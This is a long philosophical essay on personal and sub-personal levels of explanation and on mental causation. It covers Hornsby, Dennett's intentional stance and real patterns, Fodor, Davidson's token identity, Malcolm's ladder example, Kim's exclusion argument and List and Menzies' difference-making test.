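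McDowell accepted that neuroscience is relevant to action, but he distinguished what *enables* a fact about a person from what *constitutes* it. The woman in the street needs a working motor cortex to wave, and a stroke could take that ability away. But greeting her friend does not consist in anything her motor cortex does. Similarly, a telephone network enables someone to make a promise to a person in another city, but the promise does not consist in signals along a cable.

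William Lycan and Jerry Fodor thought that psychology could tell us what beliefs are. Lycan held that having a belief is having one or more subsystems in a certain state. Fodor held that it is standing in a computational relation to an internal representation. If the woman believes that the man across the street is her friend, something in her head represents this, and her cognitive system uses the representation to draw conclusions and choose what to do.

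The choice between these readings affects what a discovery about the brain could show. If Fodor is right and neuroscientists find no internal states that correspond to beliefs, then perhaps nobody believes anything. Hornsby disagrees, because she thinks explanations by reasons never implied that the brain contained such states. She can still accept that a discovery about the brain sometimes defeats a particular explanation, for instance by showing that a seizure raised someone's arm.

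A complication for Lycan and Fodor's approach is that even if some states of subsystems are beliefs, many others are not. Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), called these others *subdoxastic*. For example, Noam Chomsky held that children learn to talk with the help of stored grammatical information. David Marr described early vision as a series of computations that turn light intensities into edges and surfaces, but people see without having beliefs about the equations involved.

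Stich named two features that beliefs have and subdoxastic states lack. People have conscious access to their beliefs and can combine them with other beliefs to reach conclusions. For example, a linguist's brain might have used grammatical rule R since infancy. She might believe that if R holds, then some theory about English is true, yet not be ready to infer that the theory is true, as she would be if she also believed R. She might even have published a paper denying R.

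One feature can occur without the other. A post on the Brains blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge a principle of syntax true but not to draw the obvious conclusion from it. It is hard to say whether this person believes the principle.

Many philosophers now call subdoxastic states "sub-personal", which gives the term two meanings. Drayson finds that an argument by José Bermúdez confuses them. Bermúdez argues that Fodor's theory is about sub-personal architecture and that sub-personal states are cut off from conscious self-criticism, so Fodor cannot explain self-criticism. The first premise is true if "sub-personal" covers every state of a subsystem, including beliefs, but the second is true only of subdoxastic states, so the conclusion does not follow. If Fodor and Lycan are right, beliefs are states of subsystems, and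 personal and sub-personal explanations can describe the same state.

### The soul at the pineal gland

Hornsby's main argument for keeping the levels apart begins with Descartes, who held that the soul moves the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain. The gland then drives fluids, which he called animal spirits, through the nerves to the muscles. The usual objection is that an immaterial soul could not push a gland. Hornsby thinks the account has another fault, which would remain even if the soul were physical.

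When someone raises a hand, the soul must have willed the hand to move, not the gland, because people who raise their hands don't have glands in mind. An agent can move something either directly or by moving something else, and the second way requires knowing how one affects the other. A golfer can move the ball because she knows what swinging the club will do to it. The soul has no such knowledge about the gland, so it cannot use the gland to move the hand, and if it moves the hand directly from inside the skull, that is psychokinesis.

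A physicalist may replace the soul with a small part of the brain, identifying the woman's trying to raise her hand with a brain event that involves this part. Hornsby asks whether the part moves the hand directly or indirectly. It is too far away to move the hand directly, and it lacks the knowledge of nerves and muscles it would need to do so indirectly. Hornsby thinks both accounts leave out the woman, who can move her hand without knowing how her nerves work.

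The obvious reply is that neurons are not agents. They cause the hand to move as one domino knocks over the next, without knowing anything. Hornsby anticipates this reply and answers that an account which mentions only such causes leaves out what makes agency intelligible.

She may be right about that, but Davidson does not have to offer such an account. He can say that the woman is the agent and that her trying is an event, one that is also a neural event. The requirement of knowledge then applies to the woman, not to her neurons. Hornsby's argument works against anyone who puts an agent inside the head, but Davidson put only an event there. To refute him, Hornsby must also show that the woman's trying cannot be thought of as a physical event at all, and the comparison with Descartes does not show this.

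### The intentional stance

In the early 1970s Dennett described three ways of predicting what a chess-playing computer will do. From the *physical stance*, an opponent would work out the next move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, she would assume that the machine works as designed and follow the steps of its program. From the *intentional stance*, she would treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules, so if only one move saves its queen, she would expect that move.

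Dennett said that she can do this without taking seriously the idea that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He then applied the intentional stance to people, their subsystems and even thermostats, and held that "belief" has the same sense in every case.

Hornsby thinks this abandons the original distinction, which was supposed to keep the understanding of people as agents separate from explanations of their parts. If a person's beliefs are only what we ascribe when we find it useful to treat her as rational, psychologists can explain them in terms of her subsystems. They can describe the subsystems as if they had simpler beliefs, and show how a system made of them would behave as if it had more complicated ones. All that remains is a distinction between a whole and its parts, like the one between a gas and its molecules. The theory of molecular motion is at a different level from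 the gas laws, but it explains the same things they do.

Hornsby proposes to separate real ascriptions from "as if" ones. Her word processor behaves as if it believed she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it has no beliefs. Psychologists can keep describing subsystems this way because such descriptions help explain how people come to have their abilities.

This proposal needs an account of what makes an ascription real. Hornsby answers that a whole range of psychological concepts applies to people, and hardly any of it to a thermostat. She regards the difference between people and wasps as one of kind. But more of the range applies to a dog than to a wasp, which suggests a difference of degree, as Dennett thought.

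Dennett never accepted that he had given up the distinction, and he later argued that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are real. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness*, defends him against McDowell, arguing that Dennett's work keeps the levels sharply apart once we understand what it means to ascribe content to a part of a person.

### Two levels without two events

In 1969 Dennett argued that because pains and brain states belong in different explanations, it makes no sense to identify them. This does not follow, because a description can pick out a cause without explaining its effect. For example, "the most newsworthy event of the day" can pick out the event that made a bridge fall without explaining why the bridge fell. To rule out identity, Dennett needed his other claim, that mental words do not refer to anything. Hornsby knows that many philosophers think Dennett's argument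 is bad for this reason, and has tried to repair it in other work.

Whether token identity is true is a separate question from whether theories of a person's parts can explain what personal explanations explain. Someone who accepts token identity can answer the second question either way. Davidson, for example, accepted token identity but kept explanations by reasons separate from physics.

| | Personal level autonomous | Personal level explained from below |
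|---|---|---|
| **Token identity accepted** | Davidson | Lycan; Fodor, if he chooses identity |
| **Token identity rejected** | Dennett in 1969, on pain; Hornsby; McDowell | The later Dennett, perhaps |

Lycan goes further than token identity by identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of state in subsystems. Fodor did not say whether a particular belief is identical to a computational state or only supervenes on one, and he later doubted that the question had much substance.

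No view clearly belongs in the last cell. As Drayson reads *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett treated beliefs there as useful fictions. If beliefs are fictions, no brain event is a belief, but a theory of subsystems can still explain why ascribing beliefs to people is useful. Pereboom's view that neural events constitute decisions could go in the same cell, but only if we add that neural explanations can replace explanations by reasons.

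### What the levels are levels of

For Drayson, the distinction is primarily between two types of psychological explanation. Personal explanations are "horizontal" because they explain an event by earlier events, as when we say that a window broke because a stone hit it. Sub-personal explanations are "vertical" because they explain what something can do by its parts, as when we use the molecular structure of glass to explain how it shatters.

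Dänzer gives counterexamples in both directions. Paul can identify flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. This explanation is personal, but it need not be horizontal, since Paul's knowledge need not come before his ability. Theories of how a hearer's brain processes speech are horizontal because they describe one sub-personal event leading to another.

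Dänzer therefore applies the distinction to statements. A statement is personal if it is *transparently* about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and sub-personal if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that anyone who fully understands the statement can see what it is about. This qualification keeps the definition neutral about functionalism. Some functionalists think that "Paul believes that snow is white" is really about Paul's internal organisation, but even they must admit that this is not obvious.

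Under this definition, "Paul has a tear in his calf muscle" is a sub-personal statement, an odd result that Dänzer accepts. The advantage is that Hornsby and Fodor can both use the definition to state their disagreement. A definition that made explanation by reasons autonomous would have settled the matter in Hornsby's favour.

Philosophers disagree about how the personal and sub-personal levels connect, which Bermúdez called the *interface problem*. In his account, autonomists such as Hornsby hold that the two kinds of explanation are independent, functionalists match personal states to states of subsystems, and a third group expects developments in psychology and neuroscience to change our everyday concepts.

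*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, finds all three approaches in Dennett's 1969 book. Dennett was an autonomist about pain. He was close to Fodor about reasons, because he wrote that a reason is someone's real reason only if an event with the same content is among the information-processing events that cause the action. He was a reviser about consciousness, replacing the ordinary word "aware" with two technical terms, one for awareness that a person can report through a linguistic subsystem and one for awareness that need not be reportable in this way.

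According to the abstract, the levels can legitimately be related in several ways, and Drayson is wrong to think that only functionalists face the interface problem. The passages show that Dennett's distinction is compatible with all three approaches. They are weaker evidence that all three are legitimate, since Dennett may have been wrong about pain or about reasons. They also make him harder to place in the table. If mental words do not refer, but sub-personal events determine what someone's real reason was, then the early Dennett's view of reasons belongs in the cell that was almost empty.

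In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert denies that there is a personal level. Philosophers have said that personal states are conscious, involve a point of view, or belong to the whole person. Rupert argues that none of these features matters to the scientific models that best explain intelligent behaviour. These models often combine personal and sub-personal states. A model may include both a memory of one's own past and a process that no one could introspect, without needing to assign them to different levels. Solids and gases also have different causal properties, but nobody concludes that they belong to different levels of nature.

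Rupert argues that philosophers can learn little about beliefs and conscious states by reflection while ignoring research on the rest of the mind, though he does not deny that people have such states. This is hard to reconcile with Hornsby's view, but she could reply that explanations by reasons were never meant to compete with scientific models. Rupert concedes that his argument may not move a philosopher who thoroughly rejects naturalism. The argument is less of a problem for Dänzer's definition, which allows a statement to be partly personal and partly sub-personal, as a description of a mixed model would be.

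## Whether a complete physical explanation leaves reasons any work

Suppose physiologists could explain every movement of the woman's arm from the state of her nerves a moment earlier. Her friend would still say that she raised her hand because she wanted to greet him. But if the state of her nerves was enough to raise the hand, her wish may have contributed nothing. Davidson's argument for token identity raises this worry because it relies on the idea that every physical event has a physical explanation.

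### A man on a ladder

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a man climbing a ladder to get back a hat that had blown onto a roof. Malcolm also imagined a complete neurophysiology, with laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m". These laws would cover every bodily movement except those due to an outside push or pull, and would not mention hats, wishes or intentions.

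The ordinary explanation relies on a different kind of principle, such as that a man who wants his hat and believes he must climb a ladder to get it will climb unless something prevents or deters him. Malcolm thought that this was true by meaning. If the man had a ladder, and neither fear of heights nor anything else kept him from climbing, but he stayed on the ground, then he did not really want his hat. A law that links a neural state to a movement is never true by meaning, however many obstacles we rule out. So discoveries about nerves could not make the principle about wanting false, but could at most show that it applies to nobody.

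Malcolm argued that if a complete neurophysiology were true, desires and intentions would not cause behaviour. If a man climbs a ladder to get his hat, and his neural state is sufficient for his movements, he would have climbed in the same way without wanting the hat, or even without intending to climb. But an effect would not have happened without its cause. The man's desire therefore did not cause his climbing, and the same goes for every desire and every movement. Malcolm added that desires which never affected behaviour would not be desires, so anyone who believes the complete theory must conclude that nobody wants or intends anything.

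This leads to a paradox. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if the theory implies that there are no intentional acts, anyone who asserts it provides a counterexample. Malcolm compared this to a man saying that he is unconscious. Other people can consistently say that the man is unconscious, but nobody could consistently assert the complete theory. Malcolm admitted that the theory might still be true.

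The paradox depends on the earlier step. If a neural explanation of someone's speech is compatible with his meaning what he says, he can assert the theory without refuting it. Malcolm himself admitted in a postscript that he had not really proved the two explanations incompatible, and he hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view.

### Pears on a scale

In 1982 the philosopher Ted Honderich raised a difficulty that remains even if the woman's decision is a physical event and causes her hand to rise. When a greengrocer puts green pears on a scale, the pointer moves because of their weight, and their colour makes no difference. Honderich asked which properties of a mental event are relevant to its effects, like the pears' weight, and which are irrelevant, like their colour.

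According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Properties and Causal Relevance*, he held that only properties that appear in strict laws are causally relevant. Davidson says mental properties never appear in such laws. So the woman's decision moved her hand because of its physical properties, and the fact that it was a decision to greet someone mattered no more than the greenness of the pears.

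*Epiphenomenalism* is the view that the mental has no effects. Honderich's objection leads to an unusual version of it, in which mental events have effects but their being mental makes no difference to what those effects are. *An Idle Threat* (1999), a thesis defending Davidson, attributes a similar charge to Jaegwon Kim and Ernest Sosa.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's argument, which he developed from 1989 onwards, does not need strict laws. It starts from the idea that a sufficient cause leaves no room for another. Applied to the woman's hand, its premises are:

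1. The woman's decision to wave was a sufficient cause of her hand's rising.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The rising of her hand had one, the neural event *n*.
3. The decision is distinct from *n*.
4. An event has two distinct sufficient causes only in cases of overdetermination, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it.
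5. The rising of her hand was not a case of overdetermination.

These cannot all be true, since premises 2 to 5 imply that the decision did not cause the hand to rise. Kim aimed the argument at materialists who believe in mental causes but will not reduce the mental to the physical. He preferred to give up premise 3 wherever a reduction is available.

Davidson also rejects premise 3, since he thinks that the decision is *n*. Kim counts events more finely, so on his view the decision could be *n* only if the mental and neural properties were the same. But even someone who counts events as Davidson does can restate the argument in terms of properties. If *n*'s neural property was sufficient to raise the hand, it is hard to see what the further property of being a decision could add.

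### What is left for the agent to do

The woman herself may also seem to contribute nothing to her action. If her desires and beliefs cause her hand to rise, as Davidson holds, it is unclear what she does. A. I. Melden wrote in 1961 that an agent in this position would be "a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him". Philosophers call this the problem of the *disappearing agent*.

Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, argues that the disappearing agent problem has the same structure as Kim's exclusion problem. Three claims seem plausible: agents cause the results of their actions, mental events cause those results, and agents are distinct from mental events and belong to a different level. These claims conflict only if we add that a result cannot have distinct causes at two levels.

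Kim starts from neural causes and uses this exclusion principle to conclude that the decision did nothing. Melden and Richard Taylor started from the agent as cause and used it to conclude that her desires were not causes. Someone who started from the decision could use it to argue that neurons never raise anyone's arm. The principle doesn't determine which cause to start from, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

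A decision may be identical to a neural firing, since both are events, but the woman is not an event and so cannot be identical to her decision. Some philosophers have looked for a part of her mind that plays her role. David Velleman suggested states that perform the function of an agent, and Harry Frankfurt appealed to the desires that a person wants to have. Wallace, in *Agency*, objects that this replaces her with a proxy without explaining how she causes what the proxy causes.

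Wallace compares a ballet with the movements of the dancers. The ballet is not identical to the dancers, but it does not happen in addition to their dancing. In the same way, the woman can cause her hand to rise because events in her mind cause it. *Action, movement, and neurophysiology* (Locke 1974) likewise holds that an action differs from a mere movement because the agent causes it, but denies that this is a separate kind of causation.

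This seems a good answer to the charge that the agent and her mental events compete. A storm and its winds, for example, do not compete to blow down a tree. But it leaves open which mental events have to be at work for the agent to count as acting. Wallace suggests that Davidson's unnerved climber did not act when his grip loosened, because his fear was too insensitive to the rest of his mind. That is plausible, though Wallace only sketches the idea.

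### If there is only one cause

Alvin Goldman answered Malcolm in 1969. He agreed that, overdetermination aside, a desire causes behaviour only if the behaviour would not have happened without it. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the desire unnecessary. Winning the final by three goals is sufficient for a team to win the cup, but the team would not have won the cup without winning the final. Similarly, the man's neural state may be sufficient for his climbing, even though he would not have been in that state or climbed if he had not wanted his hat.

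Token identity explains how this could be so. If the man's intention is the neural event that moved his legs, then without the intention that cause would have been missing. Malcolm considered this reply and rejected it. He thought it meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain, and he saw no way that having an intention could turn out to be the same property as being in a neural state. Davidson does not need the two properties to be identical, because on his view one event can have both.

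In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett also argues that the two explanations are compatible, but he sets aside the question of identity. He begins with cases in which a neural explanation seems to defeat an explanation by reasons. A man appears to aim a kick at someone, but a doctor finds that an epileptic discharge contracted his leg muscles. Another man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects hatred and a neighbour suspects a bet, until a surgeon finds damage in the speech centre of the man's brain. Dennett thinks such examples mislead us. We usually turn to physical explanations when something has broken down, so we easily blame the physical explanation for an effect of the breakdown.

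One of Malcolm's own examples supports Dennett. A boy runs after a ball, and a technician can predict every movement of his limbs from the states of his nervous system, without mentioning the ball. But light from the ball reaches the boy's eyes and affects those states, so if the ball had rolled left, he would have run left. Malcolm then supposes that the technician controls the boy's nervous system. The boy might then run the same way wherever the ball went, and he would not be running after it. His movements have a neural cause in both cases, but that cause depends on the ball only in the first.

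Malcolm's argument therefore fails, but Honderich's survives. If the woman's decision is *n*, then without the decision there would have been no *n*, and her hand would have stayed down. Honderich asks whether her hand would still have risen if *n* had happened without being a decision to wave. Davidson allows that *n* could have happened that way, and the identity does not settle what her hand would have done in that case. Putting the pears on the scale was the same event as putting something green on the scale, but this does not make their colour relevant to the pointer's reading.

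### Davidson's reply

Davidson answered his critics in 1993 by rejecting the question of which of an event's properties are responsible for its effects. In his view, events cause other events, while properties matter only to how we describe and explain them. *A Powerful New Anomalous Monism* objects that this sort of view gives a poor account of what properties do in causation. Davidson's view also makes it hard to say that the pears moved the pointer by being heavy, which is obviously true.

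Explanation by reasons also seems to need the idea, which Davidson rejects, that an event causes another *in virtue of* some property it has. Brewer (1998), in *Levels of Explanation and the Individuation of Events*, uses an example from Kathleen Lennon. A hypnotist arranges that Jane's next belief, whatever it is about, will make her believe that there are six apples on the table. He then gives her the belief that there are two groups of three apples there. This belief is a good reason for thinking that there are six, and it causes her to think so, but she does not think so for that reason. Any other belief would have had the same effect. Brewer concludes that a reason must cause what it explains in virtue of being a reason for it. Davidson's own example of the climber suggests the same conclusion.

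Davidson's argument about laws was stronger. He accepted that some laws about the mental hold other things being equal. For example, people who want to greet a friend and believe that waving is a way to do it generally wave. Honderich would say that such laws are not strict enough to make a property relevant. But the law that makes the pears' weight relevant to the scale's reading is not strict either, at least by Davidson's standard, because the pointer might stick or a customer might lean on the scale. If weight can be relevant without a strict law, then the property of being a decision can be too.

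Davidson also appealed to supervenience. Since a mental difference requires a physical one, and physical differences affect what events cause, he concluded that mental properties make a difference too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument gets the dependence backwards, since physical differences should explain mental ones.

A mental difference guarantees some physical difference, but not necessarily one that affects whether a hand goes up, so the inference from mental differences to behavioral ones is doubtful. Similarly, in Lewis's dot-matrix image, moving one dot can destroy the symmetry without changing how much ink the printer uses.

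Cynthia and Graham Macdonald tried to defend Davidson by saying that causes are instances of properties. On their view, the instance of deciding to wave is also the instance of a physical property, so it has the same effects. Moore and Campbell object that if an event is simple in this way, every property it has becomes causally relevant. The greenness of the pears would then help to move the pointer, which Honderich's example was meant to rule out.

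### Explaining the greeting and explaining the movement

Davidson also replies to Kim that "Why did her hand rise?" and "Why did she greet him?" need different answers, even if the rising and the greeting are one event. Physiology answers the first question and her reasons answer the second, so the two explanations do not compete.

This *dual explananda* reply (an explanandum is what an explanation explains) works quite well for the greeting. But people also use thoughts to explain effects that are not actions. In one of Dennett's examples, a man's belief that a gun is loaded gives him a heart attack. The belief would make it reasonable for him to throw himself to the floor, but not to have a heart attack. We would test whether the belief caused the attack as we test any other causal claim, by checking whether something else was enough to bring it on. Similarly, a man may blame his ulcers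 on his desire for revenge, but he is wrong if the quart of gin he drinks every day would have given him ulcers anyway.

A heart attack is a physical event with a physical explanation in the man's arteries, hormones and heart muscle. If his belief also explains it, the heart attack has two explanations, and Kim's question arises again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a decision to drink can explain the movement of a glass, and that a blow to the head can explain why a thought occurs to someone. It concludes that the reply needs more work to cover such cases.

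Kim could also challenge the reply about the greeting. If the mental supervenes on the physical, then the physical facts about the woman, her surroundings and her past guarantee that her movement was a greeting. Her reasons could then have made it a greeting only through those facts, which already have physical causes. Davidson can rightly answer that none of this makes the greeting intelligible, but Kim's argument is about what brought the greeting about.

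### Which cause makes the difference?

In 1992 Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It pecks when shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its being red has no effect. If anything, red is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Yablo concluded that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include what the effect required and leave out irrelevant detail.

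Scarlet is one way of being red, so the two properties do not compete as the two stones do. Yablo thought that a neural state relates to a mental state in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because shades of red differ in colour, while two neural states that realise the same decision need not differ mentally. But if a neural state is a way of making a decision, the physical cause no longer seems to compete with the mental one. Karen Bennett argued similarly in 2003 that causes at different levels can both be sufficient without the sort of overdetermination that premise 4 concerns.

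Christian List and Peter Menzies turned proportionality into a test in 2009. Himmelreich sets it out as two conditionals. *C* makes a difference to *E* if and only if both of these are true:

- If *C* were present, *E* would be present.
- If *C* were absent, *E* would be absent.

We apply the test by considering possible situations that are relevantly similar to the actual one. On David Lewis's standard account of such conditionals, the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is, so the first conditional is automatically true whenever *C* and *E* both occur. List and Menzies avoid this by counting some slightly different situations as equally close.

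Let *N*₁ be the neural state that realised the woman's intention to wave on Tuesday, and *N*₂ a slightly different state that would have realised it just as well. Suppose also that a physiologist has put an electrode beside a neuron that fires in *N*₁ but not in *N*₂, and that the equipment clicks when the neuron fires. The test then gives these results:

| Possible cause | Effect | If *C*, then *E* | If not *C*, then not *E* | Makes a difference? |
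|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to wave | Hand rises | True | True | Yes |
| *N*₁ | Hand rises | True | False | No |
| Intention to wave | Click | False | True | No |
| *N*₁ | Click | True | True | Yes |

*N*₁ fails the test for the hand going up because, without *N*₁, the woman would probably have had the same intention by way of *N*₂, and her hand would still have gone up. The intention fails the test for the click because she could have had it by way of *N*₂, and the equipment would then have been silent. The test therefore selects the intention when the effect does not depend on how the brain realises that intention, and the neural state when the effect does depend on this.

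Sometimes both the intention and the neural state that realises it pass the test. Suppose a stroke has damaged the woman's brain so that an intention realised by *N*₂ would not raise her hand. If *N*₁ is present in all the closest situations in which she intends to wave, her intention makes a difference to whether her hand rises. *N*₁ also makes a difference, because without it her hand would stay down whether she intended to wave or not. In this case, the movement has two distinct causes at two levels according to the test, and the exclusion principle is false.

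Himmelreich suggests that the test could also solve the problem of the disappearing agent, if the result of an action depends on the agent but not on which mental events occur in her. The test's first conditional is hard to satisfy, because the woman's presence does not guarantee that her hand rises. She was on the same street a minute earlier and did not wave. Himmelreich avoids this difficulty by taking the cause to be the agent *at the time of her acting*, but this comes close to assuming that she acts.

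Kim could answer List and Menzies in at least two ways. He could point out that their test implies that, in the ordinary case, *N*₁ did not cause the hand to rise, which is awkward because a physiologist could trace signals from *N*₁ through the spinal cord to the muscles of the arm. He could also propose a broader physical cause, such as being in *N*₁ or *N*₂ or any other state that would realise the intention. This broader state passes the test for causing the hand to rise whenever the intention does, so the test gives no reason to prefer the intention as the cause. List and Menzies might reply that only the intention explains why those neural states belong together.

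Backup causes are a further problem. Suppose a technician is ready to stimulate the woman's brain to raise her hand if she does not decide to wave. She decides to wave, so the technician does nothing. Her intention surely caused her hand to rise, but it fails the second conditional, because her hand would have risen without it.

Kim's most important answer, from his later work, is that a cause has to produce its effect, and making a difference to it is not enough. The firing of motor neurons releases chemicals that make muscles contract, and an intention seems to produce nothing more. In 1990 Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a compromise: a neural state produces the movement, while the intention "programs" for it by ensuring that some suitable neural state or other is there to produce it. Jackson and Pettit thus give reasons a place in explaining what people do, but they concede to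 Kim that reasons do not produce anything.

Kim's answer faces a problem because it may also exclude neurons as causes. Ned Block argued in 2003 that if a sufficient cause at a lower level excludes any distinct cause above it, the particles in a neuron should exclude the neuron as a cause. Kim replied that a neuron's firing is a certain arrangement and movement of particles, so there is no distinct cause to exclude. But no two firings involve the same ions in the same places, so a kind of firing is not identical to any one arrangement of particles, just as a kind of decision is not identical to any one pattern of firing. If neurons can raise arms despite this, Kim needs another reason to think that decisions cannot.

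## Whether the difference between the levels is only a matter of what we know

The suspicion that mental and neural descriptions differ only because of something about us combines three issues that need separate answers: ignorance, interests and the absence of laws. Someone may have this suspicion even if Kim is wrong and the woman's decision did raise her hand. If her decision is a neural event, the mental description adds no further event to the world. People might then talk about decisions only because they know too little physics, or because such talk suits their purposes.

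### A Martian who needs no reasons

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict, days in advance, which ink marks will report the closing prices on Wall Street. They see clouds of particles where we see brokers and bids, and they never think of anyone as having beliefs or desires, just as an engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to say that it thinks the room is cold.

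The objection is awkward for Dennett because of his reason for denying that lecterns are believers. Anyone can describe a lectern as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it will stay there. Dennett replies that this description gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. But the Martians also gain no predictive power by describing us as rational. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains the worry that being a believer would then depend on who is watching.

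Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with his other hand, or someone else could have placed the order, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Dennett thinks a Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern. Similarly, nobody understands an engine without realising that different spark plugs would work in the same socket.

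A critic might correctly point out that Martians this clever could repeat their calculations with different finger movements and find that the market did the same thing. But this helps Dennett, because the Martians would have discovered that many physically different events have the same effect. What these events have in common is that each is an order for 500 shares. The Martians would have learned this in addition to what they already knew, so it can't be a substitute for knowledge they lacked.

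If the mental supervenes on the physical, the physical facts still determine that the pattern exists. But even a complete record of how the particles actually moved would not reveal it, because the pattern concerns what would have happened if the broker had moved differently.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They overhear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call, from which it appears that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to get a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. This looks like magic to the Martian, who reaches the same prediction only by calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision.

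Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes with an Earthling already thinks of her as wanting to win. To avoid this, he suggests disguising her as a Martian. He also concludes that any creatures who make theories and communicate must regard themselves as having beliefs, so the Martians must have the idea of belief even if they fail to apply it to us.

### When a pattern is really there

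People see faces in clouds, so talk of patterns may not reassure a sceptic. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tries to say when a pattern is real. He printed six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, which made five black bars, and then changed some of the dots at random. It changed about 1% of the dots in the cleanest rectangle and half of them in the messiest, which nobody could tell from pure noise.

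Someone who wants to send a rectangle of dots to a friend can list every dot, which takes 900 bits, or describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. Dennett follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in counting a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. For Dennett, there is a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

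Information theory can show how much the bars save. If *q* is the proportion of dots that are wrong, the average number of bits needed to specify the exceptions is at least

$$900 \times \left[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right]$$

For the amounts of noise in Dennett's rectangles, and ignoring the few bits it takes to describe the bars themselves, this gives:

| Dots that are wrong | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved |
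|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

A pattern can therefore survive a lot of noise. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, describing the bars still shortens the message by nearly a fifth.

The test doesn't depend on whether people can see the pattern. If someone converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, human readers would no longer notice the bars, but the short description would still exist. Giving the rectangles short names doesn't change the result. Sending "F" takes only one letter, but a code that could name every possible rectangle of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

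Dennett's next example shows that we can need such descriptions even when no facts are hidden from us. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, each cell on a grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it was, one with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. That rule is the entire physics of the game. Nothing happens by chance and every cell is visible, so a patient person can predict the future perfectly.

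Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. A player could, in principle, use such parts to build a computer that plays chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10 trillion cells. Someone who knew the rule and could see every cell might never suspect that a game of chess was going on. If they did suspect it, they could predict the cells' behavior by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

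Predicting the chess moves is riskier than applying the rule to the cells, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. But all the information about the cells is available, so a lack of information can't be the reason anyone predicts the moves instead.

As Dennett describes Fodor's view, beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also exists, more cleanly, in their brains, just as the perfect bars existed in Dennett's program before it added the noise. In reply, Dennett started with dots that clustered gradually around five centres, and repeatedly applied a filter that made the dots in a small window take the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp bars, although nothing in the process had specified them. So people's behaviour can show a crisp pattern without a crisp original in their brains, though Fodor may still be right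 that there is one.

Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than beliefs and desires that people would stop using those concepts. Dennett agreed that a sufficiently detailed neural description would predict things that look like noise at the level of beliefs. But the more detail it includes, the closer it comes to the full list of dots, and the harder it is to use. Dennett thought Churchland might be right, but offered to bet against it.

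Compression alone is probably too easy a test. There are indefinitely many ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise, and a short description might fit the data so far by accident. A better test may be Dennett's example of a gambler, Jones, who uses a pattern to bet on the next dot, allowing for a certain number of errors, and who will go broke if the pattern is an illusion.

### Interests and answers

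Explanation may depend on us in a different way. Himmelreich mentions a car crash that people can describe in terms of forces and momentum, the driver's attention, or his social group's attitude to risk. An engineer, a psychologist and a sociologist will each choose a different description. If the choice depends on who is asking, perhaps "she wanted to greet him" is information only about her friend's curiosity, not about the woman.

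According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson accepted that causal explanations select, from everything that contributed to an effect, the factors relevant to our interests. When we explain an action, our interest is in making sense of the agent. In physics, by contrast, everything that contributed counts as the cause.

But reasons may still correspond to something real in the world. The friend's interests lead him to ask about her reasons, but they do not determine what her reasons were. He may hope that she was waving at him and then discover that she was hailing the bus behind him. Similarly, a psychologist's choice to ask whether the driver was paying attention does not determine the answer.

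Dennett similarly argues that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective matter. He later remarked that people have got rich by selling the elaborate patterns astrologers find in human affairs, but not by betting on them, which suggests that those patterns don't predict well.

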